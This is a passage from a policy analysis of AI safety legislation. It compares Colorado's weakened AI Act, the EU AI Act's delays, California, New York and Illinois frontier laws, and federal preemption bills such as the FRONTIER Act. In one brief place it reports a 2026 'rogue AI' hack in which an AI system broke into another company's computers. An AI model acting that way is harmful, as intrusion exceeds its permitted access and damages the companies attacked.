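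Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, reply that legislators know too little about AI to write good rules for it. Legislators define the technology as it exists when they vote, so their definitions soon cover the wrong things. These mistakes last because companies organise their business around the law. A large state can also spread its mistakes to the rest of the country. California's flammability standard for furniture became the national norm in practice before people understood the health risks of the flame retardants used to meet it. Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most AI harms to the courts. Failing that, they want sunset clauses, mandatory reviews and "sunrise" clauses, which delay a duty until regulators can enforce it.

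Another objection is that a broad AI statute is more likely to collapse than to last too long. Such a statute burdens employers, banks, landlords and software companies at once and gives them a shared reason to fight it, as American regulatory statutes did in the early 1970s. The record is short, but so far it fits the prediction of collapse better than Dickinson and Frazier's.

### Colorado's AI Act

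In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI decisions. It concerned discrimination rather than frontier safety, and covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, loan, home, insurance or medical care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law presumed a business had done so if it ran a risk management programme, assessed each system's impact, reviewed it every year, told people when AI was helping to decide about them, and let them correct their data and appeal. Businesses also had to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. These duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026.

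Colorado's AI law lacked firm support from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed it while expressing "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. A month later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsors published a letter calling for changes, according to Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. An attempt to narrow the law failed in the spring of 2025, and Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the law, used a filibuster to stop a late attempt to delay it.

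Polis then put the law on the agenda of a special session that August. More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence the main bill. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had offered a complete rewrite, and the negotiators seemed close to a deal. The talks failed over a clause that would have let a victim of discrimination recover full damages from either the developer or the business using the system. Rodriguez replaced the whole bill with one that only moved the law's start date from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026. Colorado repealed the law within nine months, although Simon had concluded that it had "proven remarkably difficult to undo".

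Five prominent Democrats, including Weiser and US Senator Michael Bennet, had pushed for the 2025 delay, according to KUNC (2026), a Colorado public radio station. Polis set up a working group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended, and the group published a draft replacement in March 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement. Rodriguez introduced the replacement on 1 May. The state Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

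Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law, said the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent doomed it (Woodruff, 2026). According to LexBlog's more complete explanation, business pressure and the working group determined most of the content of the changes, while the lawsuit and federal hostility to state AI laws affected their speed. That seems right, since Polis and business groups wanted changes long before xAI sued.

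### What Colorado dropped and kept

Colorado's new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, along with the requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The law mostly leaves people with the right to be informed and to complain.

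Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a lender that uses software to score applicants must tell them so beforehand, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the lender turns down an applicant with a low score, it must explain in plain language within 30 days what part the software played. She can correct false data about herself, but not the score. She can also ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the software, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

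The act also requires developers to document their systems' limits for the businesses that use them. It exempts much of the health sector and most decisions by insurers that already follow Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. However, the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 and the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee for the first year.

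This is retrenchment, though the 2024 act had flaws. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and the new act voids contracts that shift a company's liability for discrimination onto someone else. Consumer advocates on the working group defended the result as a fair compromise. But the 2024 act was mainly meant to make companies look for bias before it hurt someone, and they no longer have to. Rodriguez told a committee that the bill had been "whittled down to no testing, no requirements".

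In October Weiser published draft rules for this version and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, replied that such a promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve more months. As of late November, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If it does, Colorado will have gone more than two and a half years without enforcing any version of its AI law.

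California's privacy regulator has written rules on the same subject under the state's existing Consumer Privacy Act, and they take effect the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law, which covers more situations because it applies to software that merely assists a decision and exempts no organisation for being small. California's rules apply only to larger businesses and data traders, and only where software effectively replaces human judgement. But they generally require a business to let people opt out of the software or appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. So on this subject, an agency using an older statute has matched a good part of what Colorado achieved with a new one.

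### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It regulates general-purpose models and, much as Colorado's first law did, high-risk uses.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. It states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Most leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

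The Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. No American legislature has enacted anything as close to a power to stop a release.

High-risk systems were meant to face their own duties from the same day. But nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin (2026) describes as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. It delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI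 approved* explains, and the standards were unfinished.

The omnibus strengthened some parts of the law. It banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse, and the bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also enlarged the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models.

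It is unclear whether the delay to the high-risk rules is retrenchment. It resembles the sunrise clause that Dickinson and Frazier recommend, and companies would have struggled to comply without standards. But it removes at least 16 months of protection due under the 2024 law and gives opponents that much longer to seek further cuts. If the EU postpones the rules again once the standards are ready, the delay will look much more like retrenchment.

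### SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required more of frontier developers than any state law since. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, developers would have needed to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies renting out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

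Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since small models might prove just as dangerous. He then commissioned a report from a group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used its recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

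Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire independent evaluators, but they removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of employees the whistleblower clause protects.

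New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, as is common in New York. The amended act drops the ban on unsafe releases, cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopts much of California's wording. New York also removed the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in its original bill. The act keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

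Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois copied most of its definitions from the other two states but is the first to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law bars local governments from regulating AI.

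| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some expensive modified versions | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, incident reports, customer checks by computing providers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
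| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Developers disclose whether they used any | Developers disclose whether they used any | Yearly audit, starting in 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Only California's law is in force, so New York and Illinois have not been able to enforce theirs. The main duties apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year, and the maximum fines are tiny for them. The laws' deterrent effect probably depends more on bad publicity and on whether a state attorney general treats each broken promise in a framework as a separate violation.

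### Definitions that age

Dickinson and Frazier predicted in 2025 that a threshold based on computing power would soon cover far more models than legislators intended. In May 2026, however, CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. About 15 more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where the EU's heaviest duties apply but not the American states' heaviest duties.

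The American count is probably too low, because developers rarely say how much computing power they used. The list contains no model from Anthropic, yet the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named Anthropic among the companies the Illinois law covers. To determine whether the law applies, a regulator may have to rely on a number that only the company has.

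New York's RAISE Act shows how quickly a more specific definition can become outdated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, and an earlier version of the bill covered models made by distillation. CSIS points out that someone could get the same result with a different technique and avoid the rule. Legislators dropped the clause before they settled the final text.

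The revenue threshold exempts a small company whose model crosses the computing threshold, but it does nothing about a dangerous model below the computing threshold. The EU lets the AI Office designate such a model individually. An early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report on dangerous smaller developers, but adding them to the law would still have taken a new statute. The enacted version kept only a yearly review, in which a state department recommends changes to the definitions. The EU's approach is faster, but it depends on officials being willing to use it.

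Legislators have partly avoided the problem of not knowing enough by letting companies write the detailed rules. A statute that requires a developer to follow its own safety framework doesn't go out of date when testing methods change, but it may never require more than the company was willing to promise.

### Why some laws held

Colorado's first law and the EU's high-risk rules covered very many organisations, most of which don't build AI. California, New York and Illinois each regulate only a few rich developers, and none of these laws has been weakened since its final text became law. The EU comparison is the most useful because the same legislators passed both parts of the AI Act on the same day. They later postponed the high-risk rules, which burdened thousands of companies, but kept the general-purpose rules, which burdened a few. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of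 rules were not equally ready to apply. The Code of Practice missed its deadline but still came out a few weeks before the general-purpose duties began, while the standards for high-risk systems were unfinished when the EU postponed those rules.

The number of companies a law covers cannot fully explain what happens to it. SB 1047 would have covered few developers, and it failed. New York's original bill also covered few, and the governor removed its strongest parts before signing the amendments. A few companies can win without allies if a law threatens them seriously enough. A law that covers more companies seems to draw more opponents, and each opponent seems to fight harder when the law's duties are heavier.

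A long wait between a law's passage and its first duties gives opponents time to organise. Colorado allowed more than 20 months after signature, which left room for a regular session and a special session before the original date, and delaying that date added another session. The EU allowed two years for most high-risk systems, and California allowed three months for SB 53. Complicated duties on many businesses need more preparation, so long waits tend to come with broad laws, which makes it hard to tell how much harm the wait does by itself.

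Industry consent helps a statute survive, though companies consent partly because the duties are mild. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI stayed apart from the technology lobby that fought the Illinois law, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Consent is also less reliable than it looks. The president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce praised the state's replacement law in May, but by October the national Chamber was asking for another year's delay.

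### Whether narrow laws last because they require little

Critics can argue that the frontier laws have survived only because companies already do most of what they require. In support, CSIS found that states enacted modest approaches that mirror industry practice, while the strictest ones failed. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener now calls narrowing the law a mistake. SB 53 defines most reportable incidents by death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an AI system could break into another company's computers without triggering a report.

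The reply is largely right about how these laws passed. Before they took effect, legislators and governors removed the provisions that developers most disliked, so the laws' survival doesn't show that strict duties can last. The comparison with Colorado's act is therefore too favorable to the narrow laws, because most of their retrenchment happened during drafting.

It is less accurate about the laws' value, because some companies were not doing what the laws now require. A 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantial testing for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Companies could previously drop a safety promise without penalty, but a large developer that breaks its published framework in California now risks a fine.

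Legislators have also begun to add to the narrow laws. Illinois took California's text and added audits. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. At the start of December, California's attorney general and a state senator announced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). These additions strengthen the policy through layering, which never had a chance to happen with Colorado's broad law.

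The Illinois audit requirement will show whether such additions can survive. California and New York both removed a similar duty under industry pressure, and developers don't have to comply with the Illinois requirement until January 2028, which leaves opponents about 13 months to seek another delay or an exemption. Audits may have a better chance than Colorado's impact assessments did, because only a few rich companies will pay for them and two of the largest did not join the campaign against the law. If legislators weaken the audits anyway, critics will have a strong case that frontier laws last only while they require little of developers.

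## Federal AI bills and the price of preemption

Illinois legislators could still weaken their audit requirement before it starts in 2028, but Congress could cancel it, even in a bill meant to make AI safer. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, which is called preemption. Congress often specifies which state laws it means to override. Several of the 2026 federal AI bills offer developers preemption in exchange for new duties.

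### Floors, ceilings and freezes

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, as the federal minimum wage does. A ceiling stops states from requiring more than federal law requires. A freeze forbids state rules and puts no federal rule in their place. The clause in the 1974 benefits law that Hacker studied worked much like a freeze, because it stopped states from regulating employers' self-funded health plans while federal law set few requirements for those plans.

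A federal ceiling can add protection in one state and remove it in another. If Congress copied California's duty to publish a safety framework and barred states from going further, residents of 47 states would gain a rule, but Illinois would lose its audits and New York would lose its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. This would be retrenchment for those two states, even though Congress would not have voted on a repeal bill.

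If a later Congress repealed the federal duty but kept the preemption clause, states would still be barred from regulating, with no federal duty in place of their rules. A hostile Commerce Secretary could get close to the same result by never enforcing the duty. In Pierson's terms, preemption can be systemic retrenchment, because it takes away the states' power to fill the gap.

The wording of a preemption clause determines how many state laws it displaces. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares the common versions. A clause covering state laws "relating to" AI would displace any state law connected to AI. The federal spam law is much narrower, displacing only state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, so judges look at the state law's wording. Under many other clauses, judges look at what the state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*,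 the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

### From a ten-year freeze to an executive order

The first major federal attempt to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year freeze, which the House passed in 2025 as part of a tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from regulating AI models and automated decisions, except through general laws and laws meant to spread the technology. According to *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban* (Kohler, 2025), Senate Republicans first made the ban a condition for receiving federal funds, then dropped it. Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus had opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support for a compromise, arguing that Congress should pass its own rules on children's safety and privacy before blocking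 the states.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because some senators who had wanted the freeze voted to remove it once they knew it had lost.

In November 2025 President Trump demanded a single federal standard, and Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. They dropped it in early December for lack of support. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, which relied on pressure because a president cannot override state laws by executive order alone. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the Commerce Department considered onerous. It also asked the FCC to consider a disclosure standard that would displace state ones. The net neutrality litigation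 suggests that the FCC could not displace state standards unless it first showed that it had authority over AI developers.

The order's most visible result was the Justice Department's part in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, which mainly sped up a rewrite that the state's politicians already wanted. Other states kept passing AI laws.

In March 2026 the White House set out the AI statute it wanted. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting consumers and children, and could still decide how their own agencies use AI. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the plan, while legislators in states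 with strong AI laws objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Jung (2026) concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need a deal between the parties even with all three branches of government involved.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 freeze, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. They released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that AI policy will last only if both parties write it. Research on repeal partly supports this argument.

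The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the duties. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and hire an outside auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework, as in Illinois, and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could sue. CAISI's authorised budget would rise to $100 million a year, from the $15 million it receives now.

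In return, the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use and deployment. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that this distinction fails because developers do all the core safety work before release. A state rule on what a chatbot may tell a child concerns deployment, for example, but a company may be able to comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks courts would look past the label in such cases, so some state laws on children's chatbots might be preempted. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

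In July the sponsors replaced the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose preemption clause covers only outside audits, incident reports, and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate the use of AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Public Knowledge, a group that had objected to the draft's preemption, now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. However, the new clause has no end date, while the draft's broader preemption was temporary.

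The preemption clause also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill's federal duties fall only on developers above a computing threshold. A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports from the maker of a smaller but dangerous model, even though no federal duty would apply. The state could argue that the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, but the wording on incident reports refers to any AI model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Commerce official could widen this gap by raising the federal thresholds by rule, and the states would not regain power over the developers this exempted.

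Preemption could also take effect before the federal minimum requirements for frameworks exist. Commerce would have 180 days to write them, and nothing in the preemption clause delays preemption until they are finished.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and a decision would be due within 30 days of the request. Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A repeat of the 18-day restriction on Anthropic would therefore still end before a judge could review it, but Anthropic would be told the basis for the order and the conditions for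 lifting it.

No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. The bill would thus take away part of the power Commerce claimed under export law in June. A Secretary might try to keep using export law by citing a different danger, such as foreign military intelligence, and the developer could then sue.

The bill also displaces some state law on auditors. Nobody could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct to a high standard. Bullock warns that auditors paid by developers will tend to compete by causing the least trouble. Commerce would have to prevent that mostly through its power to revoke licences.

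The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that fails to pass by early January 2027 will die with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, which Democrats will control.

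### The other federal proposals

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a separate bill, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge these decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models.

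| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcer | State laws | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits | CAISI, federal and state attorneys general | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Replaced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, in tiers by size, plus emergency orders | Commerce, federal and state attorneys general | Displaces laws on three catastrophic-risk subjects, with no end date | Introduced in July; no floor vote by mid-September |
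| Senate draft | Duty of care, possible block on release | Federal government; details unsettled | Would override state AI laws | No public text by mid-September |

The House plans of November rely more on government testing. The SAFE AI draft provides for government evaluators and a power to block models, but most of its duties would not start for 18 months. That delay would make any preemption clause especially harmful. If state laws lost force when the president signed the bill, people would have neither the old protections nor most of the new ones during the wait.

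The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined another plan for legislation, though not a bill, in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

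### One national standard or state laws as well

Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules and give developers clear duties, according to his office. Concern about a patchwork is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for frontier safety, where Illinois and New York copied much of California's text. The FRONTIER Act would impose uniformity mainly where states already largely agree, and would leave in place most state laws on chatbots, privacy and automated decisions, which differ far more.

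The better argument for a national standard is that states can't regulate AI safety well on their own. Bullock points out that Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to follow generally accepted standards, but gives no agency explicit power to define those requirements. Under California's law, xAI can comply by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. The Commerce Department could write minimum standards for both audits and frameworks, and it has long experience with complex rulemaking. Bullock also argues that the federal government will need technical staff if AI becomes a serious national security problem, and that it can't recruit them in a few months.

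But this argument supports adding federal rules, and Congress could make them a minimum that states may exceed. Getting Republican and industry support, however, requires preemption. Bullock would accept preemption if it displaced only the state laws that the federal rules replace, a trade he calls one-to-one.

Opponents mostly worry that preemption would block future state laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the June draft turns a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States have kept adding to their frontier laws, while a federal law written in 2026 might be good for its time and then stay unchanged for a decade. This seems the strongest objection because Congress rarely updates its statutes.

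ARI would accept preemption on conditions. The government would have to make the standards mandatory and enforce them, and developers could not be the only ones to set them. Models would need safeguards against any dangerous capabilities and would have to pass testing before release, with further testing afterwards. Officials would have a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a model. The government would carry out independent checks at first, because a private market for them does not yet exist. Preemption would then cover only the specific function that Congress had taken over, and complying with federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under other laws.

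The FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions. Commerce would set minimum requirements, emergency orders would follow a procedure, and the clause on state law is fairly narrow. But the bill relies on private auditors from the start. They would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could justify a serious danger by pointing to large benefits. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The clause on state law does not mention whistleblowers, so California's protections would probably survive.

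Congress could reduce the risk of a later freeze by adding a sentence to the bill saying that it displaces state laws only while the matching federal duty is in force and Commerce is enforcing it. Judges could easily tell whether a duty still existed, but they would struggle to decide whether Commerce was enforcing it adequately.

### A Californian under the three-year freeze

The June draft is the clearest example of the trade because its sponsors named the California laws it would affect. If Congress had enacted it in January 2027, a resident's position would have changed roughly as follows:

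| Protection | Without the draft | During the freeze | After January 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety frameworks | State duty, up to $1 million per violation | Federal duty with minimum standards, up to $1 million a day | Federal duty, and the state one again |
| Outside audits of developers | Developers say whether they used any | Mandatory, by licensed auditors | Still mandatory |
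| Summaries of training data | Developers must publish them (AB 2013) | No duty for most developers | State duty again |
| Marks on AI-made images, sound and video | Required of large services (SB 942) | Partly replaced by voluntary standards | State duty again |
| Lawsuits over harm | Allowed under general state law | Still allowed against developers, but not against auditors for losses from models they audited | The same |
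| New state laws on AI development | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

A California resident would gain most from the audits, which the state's legislature considered and dropped. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, adds that the state attorney general could receive the confidential reports and help enforce the federal rules. But the audits might achieve less than they seem to. Bullock could not find a clear penalty for a developer that hires an auditor, hands over its records and then ignores the auditor's advice.

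Other losses are less certain. Bullock expects the draft to displace some of the California privacy rules on automated decisions that take effect in January 2027, but Trahan's office says general privacy laws would survive. Rules on how employers use hiring software look safe, but the draft might displace rules that affect how models are trained. Staff at AI companies might lose protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law, because the draft protects only reports of federal violations.

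The largest loss from preemption could be the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2030. For example, the draft would have blocked California's newly announced bill to slow AI development.

When the three years ended, California probably would not need to pass its old laws again. The Supreme Court held in 1886 that a state insolvency law came back into force once Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy act. The federal duties would continue, so developers would have to obey both sets of rules.

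Developers would therefore have a strong reason to seek an extension, and they might get one. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Still, an extension needs a vote, so a deadlocked Congress would return power to the states. By contrast, deadlock would end the protection provided by the reporting power in the Defense Production Act, which expires unless Congress renews it.

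## Who would defend an AI safety law and who would attack it

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in 2027 and a later Congress tries to repeal it. The developers could quickly calculate how much repeal would save them, but the people the law had protected would not know it had protected them. When an auditor finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, nobody gets hurt, so nobody can point to an injury when asking a senator to keep the audits.

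Supporters of safety laws can point out that voters already worry about AI, a few developers ask for regulation, accidents attract attention, and firms that test models would have a business to protect. How much any of this helps depends on what each group would lose without the law.

### What each group has at stake

No legislature has yet repealed a frontier safety law, so the last column of this table is a forecast.

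| Group | What the law gives it | What the law costs it | Would it notice a repeal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | Rivals have to meet the same minimum | Audit fees, staff time, disclosure, perhaps a delayed release | At once |
| Smaller AI firms | Better-tested models to build on, and exemption from most duties | Lost service if officials suspend a model they rely on | Few would |
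| Evaluators and auditors | Customers who have to pay them | Licensing rules | At once, as lost income |
| Insurers | Audit results and incident data, where they can get them, for pricing cover | Little, unless the law also governs their own software | Only those insuring AI companies |
| Unions | Whistleblower protection, in laws that include it | Little | Probably not, unless the law also covers jobs |
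| Parents' groups | Little, since few child-safety problems count as catastrophic risks | State child-safety laws, if preemption is broad | Only if repeal affected children |
| State attorneys general | Power to sue and access to reports | Staff time, and any state laws that Congress displaces | Yes |
| Safety organisations | Much of what they campaigned for | Almost nothing | At once |
| General public | A lower risk of catastrophe | Perhaps slower releases or higher prices | Only after an accident |

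People in the AI industry have given large sums to both sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (campaign groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, a network that wants binding rules on frontier developers.

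A developer that already pays for careful testing has good reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. It would probably defend a rule it already meets more firmly than a government power to block its next release, though Anthropic says it supports such a power if the process is transparent. But one of the law's best-funded defenders would be a company the law regulates, and if Anthropic changed its position, the safety side would lose a large part of its campaign money.

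Companies that use AI can be stronger opponents than companies that build it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, compares two Colorado bills. The first, in 2021, proposed rules on insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. The second, a year later, proposed limits on facial recognition in schools and police forces. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry group and one from Clearview AI, which sells the software, and some Republicans voted for it.

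A frontier law looks more like the facial recognition bill, because it puts no duties on the banks, landlords and insurers that buy AI. But developers are no longer the inexperienced lobbyists they were in 2022. Customers can also turn against a frontier law if officials use it to halt a model, as Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable 5 showed.

Audit firms would notice a repeal immediately, but they will have little to defend until the Illinois audits start in 2028. Even a thriving audit industry would have more reason to protect the requirement to hire auditors than to protect strict standards.

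State attorneys general would usually have a reason to defend an AI safety law, because its repeal would take away a power they can use in public. They are not always reliable defenders, however. Colorado's Phil Weiser pushed to delay the AI law he was supposed to enforce.

Some industries may support AI rules because AI threatens their business. In Idaho in 2019, the head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped draft a law on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Such software threatens the companies because they earn nothing when courts release people without bail. Such allies can help pass a law, but they want to slow a competitor and may lose interest in safety rules that don't.

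### Public concern and votes

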